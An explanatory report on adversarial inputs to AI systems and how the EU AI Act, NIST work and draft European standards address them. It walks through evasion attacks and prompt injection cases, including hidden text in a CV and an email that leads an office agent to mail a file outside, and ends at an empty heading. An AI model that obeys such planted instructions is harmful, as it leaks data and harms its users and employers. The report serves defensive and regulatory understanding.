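# Making AI systems resist adversarial inputs: EU and NIST security requirements and procurement clauses

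## What is an adversarial input, and how can it make an AI system act unsafely?

An adversarial input is an input designed to make an AI system give a wrong output or take an unsafe action. It can be a photograph, a sentence, a file or a web page, and it often looks ordinary to a person. The European Union's AI Act, the technical standards under it and the publications of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) address such inputs, and public buyers in Europe and the US write protection against them into contracts.

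Adversarial inputs are older than today's AI systems. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the research field, dates the field's first papers to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a filter and leave it readable. Spammers misspelled the words that filters associate with spam and padded their messages with words typical of legitimate mail. In 2005 they began to put the message inside an attached image. When filter makers added software to extract text from images, spammers covered the images with random patterns to defeat it. The problem drew wider attention in 2014, after researchers made neural networks misidentify objects in photographs by changing the photographs in ways that people could not see.

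Most of the rules and tests in this area concern evasion, which exploits how a predictive model calculates its output, and prompt injection, which exploits how a language model receives its instructions.

### Evasion: small changes that add up

A predictive model takes an input and returns a label, such as "spam" or "stop sign", or a number. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the model returns the wrong output. Researchers call the use of such inputs "evasion".

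A linear classifier, the simplest predictive model, multiplies each input value by a fixed weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. For example, a classifier might have 100 input values, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and 100 weights, each either 0.1 or −0.1. It labels an item "harmful" if the total is above zero and "harmless" if it is below zero. An attacker who wants an item that scores 0.3 to pass can lower every value that has a positive weight by 0.05 and raise every value that has a negative weight by 0.05. Each change lowers the total by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so all 100 lower it by 0.5. The score falls from 0.3 to −0.2 and the label changes to "harmless", although each value has moved by only 5% of its scale.

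Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general form. If *n* is the number of inputs, *m* the average size of a weight and *ε* the largest change allowed to any one input, the score can move by

*ε* × *m* × *n*.

The combined effect of the changes grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each change stays the same, and a digital photograph has hundreds of thousands of inputs or more. Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect because shifts in random directions mostly cancel out. In the example above, a hundred random shifts of 0.05 would typically move the score by about 0.05, a tenth of what the attacker achieves. A system can therefore perform well on noisy data and still fail when an attacker chooses the direction of each change.

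Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it made errors on 1.6% of ordinary images. When they shifted each pixel by a quarter of its range in the direction that increased the model's error, the error rate rose to 99%, though people can still read the altered images. For neural networks, which are not linear, they calculated whether slightly increasing each pixel's value would raise or lower the model's error, then shifted every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that would raise it. A shift equal to the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image can record changed the label that the image-recognition network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph.

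They concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later reported that a network's response is less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one, which counts against that explanation. The attacks work on both linear classifiers and deep networks, but the sum above is exact only for linear classifiers and gives just a first intuition for deep networks.

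A wrong label causes harm when something else relies on it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's reference work on these attacks, cites altered images that made a vision system mistake stop signs for speed limit signs, and others that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes.

### Prompt injection: instructions and material in one stream

A large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. An application built on such a model gives it a single sequence of text that combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and any documents, search results or emails the task requires. The model has no built-in way to tell which parts of this sequence are instructions and which are only material to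 work on.

David C's article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes a recruitment tool that instructs a model to score each CV against a job's requirements. One candidate adds an invisible line to their CV telling the model to approve the application. The model processes that line along with everything else and may act on it.

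A prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker enters it as a user of the system, and indirect when it is in content the model reads, as in the CV. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect kind in *Not what you've signed up for*. The attacker needs no account on the victim's system or connection to it, only a place to leave text that the system is likely to pick up, such as a website, a social media post, a code repository or an email. When they tried this on the Bing chatbot in the sidebar of Microsoft's browser, instructions on a web page affected the model even when the human reader could not see them. They also hid instructions in an image, and described short injections that only make the model fetch a longer one.

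Specialists disagree about how useful it is to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Vassilev and colleagues regard the underlying flaw as similar, since both attacks exploit systems that mix data with instructions. David C agrees that the two are similar but thinks the comparison is dangerous, because SQL injection can be fixed. A developer can send the form's contents to the database through a separate channel, and the database will never execute them. A language model has no such channel. Developers can train it to give some text priority, or mark the untrusted parts, but David C thinks prompt injection may never go away as SQL injection largely has.

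That bears directly on what a rule or a contract can demand. A buyer can require a web form with no SQL injection flaws, and a competent supplier can deliver one. On present evidence nobody can honestly promise the same for prompt injection: in a public competition that CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes, participants found at least one successful attack on each of 13 leading models. (CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST.)

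### An office agent and a hidden instruction

A chatbot under an attacker's influence can mislead its user. An agent can do more, because it is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as sending mail, running code or making payments. CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that equips it with tools. The model writes a request to use a tool, the software executes the request, and the result goes back into the model's input for the next step.

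Suppose an office worker has an agent that can read the inbox, open files on a shared drive and send mail. An attacker sends the worker an email that looks like a routine query about an invoice but contains hidden text instructing the agent to send a certain file to an outside address. The worker never has to open the email. When the worker later asks the agent to summarise the new mail, the software fetches the messages and adds them to the model's input.

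The input now holds the developer's instructions, the worker's request and the attacker's text, one after another. If the model treats the attacker's text as part of its task, it outputs a request to open the file, then a request to mail it. The software executes both because the agent has the necessary permissions. The attacker has not stolen a password or installed a malicious program, and the activity log shows an authorised agent using its ordinary tools. The worker gets a summary of the morning's mail, and the summary may mention nothing unusual.

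CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests in simulated workplaces, where attacks tried to make an AI agent send all of a user's cloud files to an unknown recipient or run a program from an untrusted address. The agent, which ran on a model from October 2024, frequently complied. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an injected instruction can also spread between email agents like a computer worm, by telling an agent to send copies of the same email to other people, whose agents then do the same.

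Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its own privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. David C applies the term to language models and draws a practical rule that an injection can do no more harm than the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If the office agent could read mail but not send it, the same hidden text could have produced a false summary but could not have mailed the file out.

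### An outsider, a user or an accident

The same file could leave the same office in other ways, and the law does not treat them alike.

In the story above, an outsider attacks through content, and the worker and employer are both victims. The user can also be the attacker. If the agent has instructions never to send personnel files outside the organisation, the worker might phrase a request to send one in a way that gets round them. This is a jailbreak, a prompt by which a user gets a model to do what its developer has trained or told it to refuse. An agent might also attach the wrong file because two files have similar names, which may cause the same damage without any attack.

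Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, which are those in uses or products that the Act subjects to its strictest design rules. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets Article 15(4) as covering unintentional errors and faults (robustness), and Article 15(5) as covering deliberate attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit a system's vulnerabilities (cybersecurity). The wrong attachment belongs under Article 15(4) and the hidden email under Article 15(5). The paper also places jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity, but the wording of Article 15(5) leaves some doubt, since an employee with a valid login is not obviously an unauthorised third party.

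Terminology is also inconsistent, so two parties who both promise "robustness" may be promising different things. Engineers use the word for how well a system keeps its performance when its inputs are faulty, unusual or hostile, which includes resistance to attack. NIST's documents differ on whether they cover failures that involve no attacker. Vassilev and colleagues leave out accidental flaws, whereas CAISI's request for information on agents lists models that misbehave without an attacker as a security risk, alongside adversarial inputs and planted backdoors.

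Some incidents fit more than one category. Greshake and colleagues describe an attack in which a user pastes text from a website into a chatbot, unaware that the site's owner has hidden instructions in it. Logs that record only what the user entered would make this look like a jailbreak, even though someone else wrote the instructions.

### The attacker's goal, access and knowledge

The claim that a system "resists attacks" is too vague to test unless it specifies an attacker. Researchers do this by stating what the attacker wants, can access and knows.

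An attacker's goal is the harm they intend to cause. Biggio and Roli classify goals using standard computer security categories. The attacker may target integrity (making the system give wrong outputs), availability (preventing legitimate users from using it) or privacy (making it leak information). For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, where the attacker wants the system to produce something its owner has blocked. Goals also differ in precision. An attacker may want a classifier to give any wrong label or one particular wrong label, and attacks can succeed far more often in tests where any wrong label counts.

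Access, which NIST calls capability, means what the attacker can control. Some attackers can submit queries to the system and see the answers. Others cannot query it but control a resource that it will read, such as a web page or an email. Attackers must also keep their inputs fit for purpose. Spam has to stay readable, and a malicious program altered to get past a scanner still has to run. An attacker with access to the training process can carry out a different attack, poisoning, by corrupting the training data or the model itself before the system goes into use. An adversarial input does not change the trained model and works only through what the system receives in operation.

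Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a "white-box" attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and internal parameters. In a "black-box" attack, the attacker knows little or nothing beyond what an ordinary user can see. Anything in between is "gray-box". Biggio and Roli note that even black-box attackers know at least what the system is for, and hence roughly what data it learned from. Such attackers can train a substitute model on similar data, attack it, and try the results on the real system. White-box tests assume an unrealistically well-informed attacker in order to estimate the worst case. Adaptive attacks are similar to white-box attacks in that they are designed or tuned with knowledge of the defence they have to beat.

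In these terms, the office attacker has a privacy goal, controls one email in the inbox and may know nothing about the agent except that it exists. A supplier who has tested the agent only by typing hostile requests into its chat window has not tested it against this attacker.

### Four kinds of instrument

Demands on the makers and buyers of AI systems come in four legal forms, and they differ in what obliges anyone to comply.

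A statute binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agree to it. The main statute here is the EU AI Act. Its articles contain the obligations, and its recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the front, explain the reasons for the articles. The recitals guide interpretation but are not strictly binding. The provider, the party that develops a high-risk system and places it on the market, must ensure that the system meets Article 15.

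A technical standard sets out in detail what a law states in general terms, including methods of testing, and following it is voluntary. The European Commission requests harmonised standards and then cites them in the EU's Official Journal. Providers who follow a harmonised standard are presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act, as Nolte and colleagues explain. A provider may take another route, but then has to show compliance without the presumption, which gives most companies a strong reason to use the standard.

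A voluntary framework is not legally binding by itself. Vassilev and colleagues state that their publication does not have the force of law, and NIST's practical guidance on these attacks is also voluntary. Such a document becomes binding when someone with the power to impose duties adopts it, such as an agency that orders its staff to apply it.

A contract clause binds the parties who sign the contract. It can require more than the statute does, and it can make a voluntary document binding by naming it. If the supplier falls short, it is up to the buyer to refuse delivery, withhold payment or go to court, as the contract and the applicable law allow. To do any of these, the buyer must be able to show that the supplier fell short.

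## What does the EU AI Act require of high-risk systems?

Providers of high-risk AI systems have duties under the EU AI Act even if their contracts with buyers omit them. Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires these systems to withstand adversarial inputs. It applies from 2 December 2027.

The EU AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs third-party assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts. The second is when the system is meant for a sensitive use listed in Annex III, in areas such as education, employment, credit and law enforcement.

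An office agent that only summarises mail fits neither description, but it probably becomes high-risk once a personnel department uses it to filter job applications. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) treat the analysis and filtering of applications as high-risk wherever it may restrict access to a job. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

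Suppose the agent does have this job. It reads applications as they arrive by email, scores them, saves the scores on a shared drive and writes to the candidates.

### Levels, benchmarks and declared accuracy

Article 15(1), as worded on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of a high-risk system to be at "an appropriate level", and the system to perform "consistently" on all three over its whole lifecycle. The paragraph contains no figures, and the Act defines neither "consistently" nor "lifecycle". Nolte and colleagues suggest that a small variance in a metric over time could count as consistency, but some variation is unavoidable and the Act sets no limit on it. "Lifecycle" might mean the years in operation or the whole period from first design to retirement. Article 2(8) exempts systems still in development from the requirements,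 unless the provider tests them in real-world conditions, so the word may mainly mean that providers should consider security at the design stage.

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to "encourage" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". It does not name cybersecurity, which could be covered only by that last phrase.

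Under paragraph 3, the provider must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the provider chooses the metric. That choice also affects how robust a system appears, because researchers usually measure robustness as the gap between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on altered data. If 5 in every 100 applicants deserve an interview and the agent rejects everyone, it is 95% accurate on both ordinary and manipulated applications. By this measure it is perfectly robust, even though it is useless for finding good applicants. Counting how many of the five it finds would reveal the failure.

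A declared accuracy figure does not measure how well a system resists attacks. Article 13 partly fills this gap by requiring the instructions for use to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. It does not prescribe a unit or a test, so one provider might report an attack success rate and another a list of safeguards.

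### Faults in paragraph 4, attacks in paragraph 5

Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when the system interacts with people or other systems. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to do this. For example, if the scoring model stopped working, the agent could pass applications to a recruiter instead of rejecting them. For systems that keep learning while in use, providers must also deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the input for later decisions. An agent that learned from its own past shortlists could become steadily more biased even if nobody attacked it.

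Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to be resilient when "unauthorised third parties" exploit a vulnerability to change their behaviour, output or performance. Nolte and colleagues trace this division between accidents and attacks through earlier documents. The 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, by an expert group the Commission appointed, treated resistance to attack as part of "technical robustness", and the Commission's 2020 white paper also grouped it with robustness. The Commission's 2021 draft of the Act moved it to cybersecurity. Recital 27 of the Act still groups it with robustness.

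The two paragraphs also differ in strength. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to faults but only "resilient" to attacks, which Nolte and colleagues take to mean a slightly lower standard for attacks. They suggest the reason is that a provider has more control over its own system's faults than over attacks. The argument is plausible, but it relies on a small difference in wording, and the Act does not state that reason. It also depends on a distinction between faults and attacks that can be hard to draw in practice. When an agent misreads a badly formatted CV, the applicant may have caused the error by accident or on purpose, and the provider may have to fix the same weakness either way.

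Paragraph 4 calls for "technical and organisational measures", whereas paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. Other EU security laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, require both. Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether the provider of a high-risk system must also take organisational measures against attacks, such as assigning staff to handle incidents. The gap matters less in practice because Article 26 requires the deployer (here, the employer) to take technical and organisational measures to ensure it uses the system according to its instructions.

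### The five verbs

Paragraph 5 ends by requiring the provider's technical solutions to include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks specific to AI. The attacks listed are poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". The Act does not define the verbs, but the personnel agent can illustrate a reasonable reading.

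An applicant sends a CV with hidden text that tells the agent to give the application top marks and to email the other candidates' scores to an outside address.

- **Prevent.** The software removes invisible text before the model reads the CV, and the agent has no permission to send files from the scores folder.
- **Detect.** A separate check notices that the agent is trying to mail a file to an address that no employee has entered, and records the attempt.
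- **Respond.** The software blocks the message, suspends the agent and alerts a recruiter.
- **Resolve.** The provider closes the gap that let the text through, and the employer rescores the applications that the agent handled while under the attacker's influence.
- **Control for.** This is the least clear of the five. It may mean limiting the harm from attacks that the other measures miss, for example by having a person approve every rejection and every message to a new address.

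Of the five verbs in the list, only "prevent" is about keeping attacks from working. The others ("detect", "respond to", "resolve" and "control for") deal with attacks that are under way or have already succeeded. The list therefore suits prompt injection, which no supplier can honestly promise to prevent completely. A provider whose only defence is a filter in front of the model has addressed only prevention, and would have to explain why the other four kinds of measure were not appropriate.

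The duty also applies to the whole system, whereas most research on adversarial inputs concerns models. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers must assess each component separately and then combine the results. For the personnel agent, the components are the language model, the software that extracts text from CVs, the mail connection, the stored permissions and any filters. Tight permissions can make up for a weak model, but even with a model that resists most injections, the system can be unsafe if the mail tool can send anything to anyone.

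### What "appropriate" leaves to the provider

Paragraph 5 qualifies the duty twice. The technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and the measures against AI-specific attacks are required only "where appropriate". The provider therefore makes the first judgement about which attacks matter, which measures to take and how much resistance is enough.

Other articles limit that freedom. Article 8 requires providers to take account of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 9 requires them to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. They must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them (including under foreseeable misuse), adopt measures to address them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also test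 the system before it goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they set in advance.

This testing rule is the closest the Act comes to a measurable standard for resisting attacks, although the provider sets the threshold. The personnel agent's provider might accept an attack success rate of 1%, for example. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 100 different CVs has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Whether that is acceptable depends on what a successful attack does. Inflating one score that a recruiter will review is less serious than losing every candidate's file.

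"Where appropriate" might excuse a provider from measures against poisoned training data if the system uses only fixed rules written by people. It is much less likely to excuse a provider from measures against hidden instructions if the system is an agent that reads email from strangers. That risk is well known, and Nolte and colleagues read "relevant circumstances" as any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect cybersecurity.

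They defend the flexible wording because nobody can anticipate every type of attack, and nobody can guarantee complete protection even against a known attack, since attackers adapt to each defence. No complex model could meet a statute that demanded full resistance, and a fixed list of defences would go out of date.

Both points justify leaving the number out of the statute, but they do not show that a provider can do without one. Unless an outside document sets a test and a threshold, two providers can each call their product "appropriate" after tests of very different severity, and a buyer cannot compare the products. Nolte and colleagues accept this and want technical standards and Commission guidelines to define the required levels and methods of evaluation. They also concede that standards can lag behind the technology, and that the Act is too new for any data on how well its requirements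 work in practice.

### Does "adversarial examples" cover prompt injection?

The Act does not name prompt injection and, read narrowly, may not cover it, because it pairs "adversarial examples" with "model evasion", and researchers use both terms mainly for attacks on predictive models. Nolte and colleagues explain the phrase in that sense, as the manipulation of samples that a trained model has to process.

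The wording of the Act supports a wider reading. "Adversarial examples or model evasion" appears in brackets after "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", a description that also fits a CV with a hidden instruction. The Act assesses a system against its intended purpose. An agent meant to score applications on their merits therefore makes a mistake when it gives top marks because an applicant told it to, even though it was built to follow instructions, just as an image classifier makes a mistake when it reads a doctored stop sign as a speed limit sign.

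The list is not exhaustive. Even if a court preferred the narrow reading, the general rule at the start of paragraph 5 would still cover any attempt by an unauthorised third party to alter a system's outputs by exploiting a vulnerability. A recital of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also uses the broader term "adversarial attacks" for attacks that exploit trained models.

"Model flaws", the last item on the list, could also cover prompt injection. Nolte and colleagues say the term is vague and has no settled meaning in machine learning. In software, a flaw is usually a programmer's error, but the other items on the list are attacks that work on models without such errors. Nolte and colleagues propose reading "model flaws" as any flaw that lets someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability.

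One way to decide whether a vulnerability is AI-specific is to imagine replacing the AI model with hand-written rules. If the vulnerability would disappear, it is AI-specific. Prompt injection is AI-specific by this test. A false date might cause a hand-written program to miscount an applicant's years of experience, but a sentence telling it to approve the applicant would have no effect.

Together, these points make a strong case that Article 15 covers prompt injection. This is still an interpretation, and no court can apply Article 15 to a provider until the duties take effect.

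### Does "unauthorised third parties" cover the user?

The sender of a hostile email is the easiest case. It makes more sense to read "unauthorised" as "without permission to alter the system's behaviour", which covers an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV. If the word meant "without permission to submit anything", that applicant would fall outside paragraph 5 because applicants are entitled to send CVs, and so would most indirect prompt injection.

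It is less clear whether an employee who jailbreaks the system counts as an "unauthorised third party". Suppose the agent has instructions to keep candidates' medical details from recruiters, and a recruiter gets round them by claiming to be running a test. The recruiter had no permission to do that, so is arguably "unauthorised". "Third party" is harder to apply, because the recruiter works for the deployer and uses the system as part of the job. A member of the public who jailbreaks a government chatbot is easier to describe as a third party, although they are also an invited user.

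Nolte and colleagues view jailbreaks as a cybersecurity matter because jailbreaks exploit vulnerabilities to get past safety constraints. This argument rests on the purpose of the rule and does not settle who counts as a third party.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, including some general image generators that lack adequate safeguards. Under recital 12, these safeguards should take account of foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable ways of circumventing them. This shows that legislators could cover hostile users explicitly, but Article 15 contains no such wording. The comparison has limited force because they wrote the two passages years apart and for different purposes.

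Article 9 probably covers an employee who jailbreaks the system, even if Article 15(5) does not. It requires providers to consider foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. It is easy to foresee that people will try to talk a chatbot out of its instructions. However, Article 9 requires the provider to manage the risk, whereas Article 15(5) would require the system itself to be resilient. A buyer who needs protection against its own staff can avoid a dispute over Article 15(5) by naming authorised users as possible attackers in the contract.

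### Credit for meeting other security laws

Providers may not have to prove their cybersecurity from scratch, because two other EU laws can count towards Article 15.

The *Cyber Resilience Act* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024) sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", broadly hardware and software sold in the EU. Under its Article 12 (reproduced by Prighter), a high-risk AI system within the act's scope is treated as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act if it satisfies three conditions. The product must meet the essential requirements for product security, the manufacturer's processes must meet those for handling vulnerabilities, and the EU declaration of conformity (the manufacturer's statement that the product complies) must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

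The condition about the declaration means that ordinary IT security cannot substitute for resistance to adversarial inputs. A declaration that covered passwords, encryption and updates but not hidden text in CVs would not show that the personnel agent has the protection Article 15 requires. Under Recital 77 of the AI Act, the product's risk assessment should likewise consider AI-specific vulnerabilities such as adversarial attacks.

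This route conflicts somewhat with what current technology can do. The Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements include that products reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, where the manufacturer's risk assessment makes that applicable. Every leading language model tested so far has been vulnerable to some form of prompt injection. Unless the requirement is applied leniently to weaknesses that nobody can remove, many agents will struggle to meet it.

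The link does not cover accuracy or robustness, so the provider must still show separately, under paragraph 4, that the system copes with faults. It also does not apply to every system. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, for instance, and may not cover a service that runs entirely on a provider's own servers.

Providers can also use the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which created a framework for EU security certificates. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a system with a certificate or statement of conformity from one of that framework's schemes is presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate or statement covers them. A certificate for the encryption in the agent's mail connection would not cover how the agent handles hostile text. Nolte and colleagues also point out that the Cybersecurity Act counts accidental events as cyber threats, whereas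 the AI Act treats accidents as a matter of robustness. A certificate could therefore cover both robustness and cybersecurity but create a presumption of conformity only for cybersecurity.

### Proof of compliance and fines

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must go through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. For most Annex III uses, including recruitment, the provider carries out this assessment itself. Of these uses, only biometric systems may need a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to do such assessments. For products under Annex I, the check on Article 15 becomes part of the assessment that the product law already requires. Where that law lets manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards, they may do so only if they have also followed standards or Commission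 specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

The provider must prepare technical documentation, including its test reports and security measures, to demonstrate compliance to the authorities and notified bodies. A buyer is entitled to the instructions for use, but generally has to negotiate for anything more. The supplier of a recruitment tool can therefore declare on its own authority that the tool resists attack, and its customers may never see the tests.

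A provider that breaches Article 15 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized firms and, under the Digital Omnibus, to companies that have recently outgrown that category. The Act accepts some remaining risk, so a successful attack is not in itself a breach. An authority would have to show that the provider's measures fell short of what was appropriate, which is difficult without an agreed benchmark.

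The Omnibus also allows fines on companies that supply providers of high-risk systems. Many of these providers build on another company's language model and cannot examine it themselves. Article 25(4) requires the provider and the supplier to specify in writing the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. It exempts most free and open-source components, but not general-purpose models. The signed text (Council of the EU, 2026) adds breaches of this obligation to the list of violations subject to the fines above.

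### The new dates

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Legislators delayed them because the technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up enforcement authorities.

| Type of system | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
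| Products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems on the market before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems on the market before those dates and meant for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The rule for older systems applies to a type and model rather than to each copy. If a provider sells one copy of a recruitment tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that tool to private companies without meeting Article 15, as long as the design does not change significantly. The amendment does not specify whether replacing the language model inside an agent counts as a significant change. Public authorities get more protection, but for a system bought in 2027 it may not apply until 2030. Until Article 15 applies to a system, a buyer who wants a binding promise that it will resist attacks has to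 get that promise in the contract.

The Omnibus left the wording of Article 15 and the rule on Cybersecurity Act certificates unchanged. It added Article 42(3), which repeats the Cyber Resilience Act link inside the AI Act. According to Recital 19, this was meant to make the link more visible without changing how the two laws interact. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act applies only from 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman. That is nine days after Article 15 of the AI Act begins to bind providers of Annex III systems.

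Other changes could narrow the article's scope. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where product laws in Section A of Annex I already give equal or better protection, and providers of products under those laws may then be exempt from parts of Articles 9 to 15. Under the Omnibus, these articles also no longer apply directly to machinery. Machinery makers will instead have to meet matching requirements that the Commission is to add to the EU's machinery law by 2 August 2028.

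The Commission still has to issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15, and most of the harmonised standards have not been published. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard, on quality management. The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is still in development.

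## How do European standards turn the law into checkable specifications?

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of protection and leaves the details largely to technical standards. The only harmonised standard available so far covers how a provider organises its work, not how well a system resists attack. The robustness standard became a new project in August 2026.

### From request to presumption

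The process starts with a standardisation request from the Commission. For the AI Act, the request went to CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards organisations of 34 countries. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists ten subjects in the request, including robustness and cybersecurity as separate items. The Commission made the request in May 2023, before the Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. A new request in 2025 set a deadline of August 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines for most of the subjects.

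Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the texts. It could not simply adopt the existing international standards because, as the JRC explains, those tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The national members comment and vote on each draft in a stage called the enquiry, then normally hold a second, formal vote on the revised text. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary shortcut that lets members skip the formal vote if the enquiry result is positive. The committee then deals with their comments in the next version, so a weakness that a national expert points out during the enquiry may remain in the first edition.

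A published standard has legal effect under the Act only once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law. The first standard cited was EN 18286, on quality management, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents as part of a broader suite. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026 and the citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation.

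Once the presumption of conformity applies, an authority that believes a system falls short has to show why. But the European Commission's 2025 request limits the presumption to the legal requirements that the cited standard, or the cited part, covers. EN 18286 gives a provider no presumption that its agent can withstand hidden instructions.

Cited standards will largely determine what "appropriate" means in practice, so it matters who writes them and how. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has asked the Commission to make their development more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

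### What the draft cybersecurity standard covers

The most important standard for adversarial inputs is prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence – Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). CEN-CENELEC's May 2026 draft supports Article 15(5). It covers only security problems specific to AI and leaves passwords, networks and other conventional IT security to other standards. JTC 21 wrote the draft for high-risk systems but states in it that it can also apply to others, so a buyer could name it in a contract for an office agent that only summarises mail.

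The draft sets out steps for the provider, illustrated here with the personnel agent from the previous section. The provider first describes the circumstances in which the system is used (the agent reads email from strangers). It then identifies vulnerabilities (the language model may obey text in a CV) and the threats that could exploit them (an applicant hides an instruction). Next, it assesses the risks, decides which it can accept, and selects measures to address the rest. Finally, it tests the system and documents the results.

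For most of the attack types that Article 15 lists, the draft groups measures under the Act's five verbs, which makes the meaning of the verbs somewhat clearer. For instance, a "control" measure is one that limits, contains or manages the consequences of an attack over time. The draft also covers organisational measures, which Article 15(5) does not mention, but the annex on organisational controls only recommends them.

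Two of the draft standard's four guiding principles limit what a buyer can expect from a supplier that follows it. Under one, a provider may replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another measure if it justifies the choice in the technical documentation. The other is that nobody can eliminate every risk and the standard does not guarantee protection against all attacks. Both principles are realistic for prompt injection, but they mean that two suppliers could follow the standard and protect their systems to quite different degrees.

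The draft's definition of risk may be a problem when the Commission reviews the draft. It describes a cybersecurity risk as potential "loss or disruption" from an incident, and a note adds that threats may harm an organisation in this way. The JRC considered a similar perspective unsuitable for the AI Act. If an applicant manipulates the agent into giving them top marks, a better candidate loses a job, even though the employer may lose very little. The draft's introduction mentions harm to safety, health and fundamental rights, so a provider could read the definition as covering those harms.

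CEN and CENELEC opened the enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the target date of 27 August 2025. The catalogue entry gives 12 January 2027 as the expected publication date. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, still listed the standard as under development in July. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation in the Official Journal. At the same pace, prEN 18282 could be cited in April 2027, seven to eight months before Article 15 starts to apply to recruitment tools, if there are no further delays and the Commission doesn't object.

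### How the draft treats adversarial inputs

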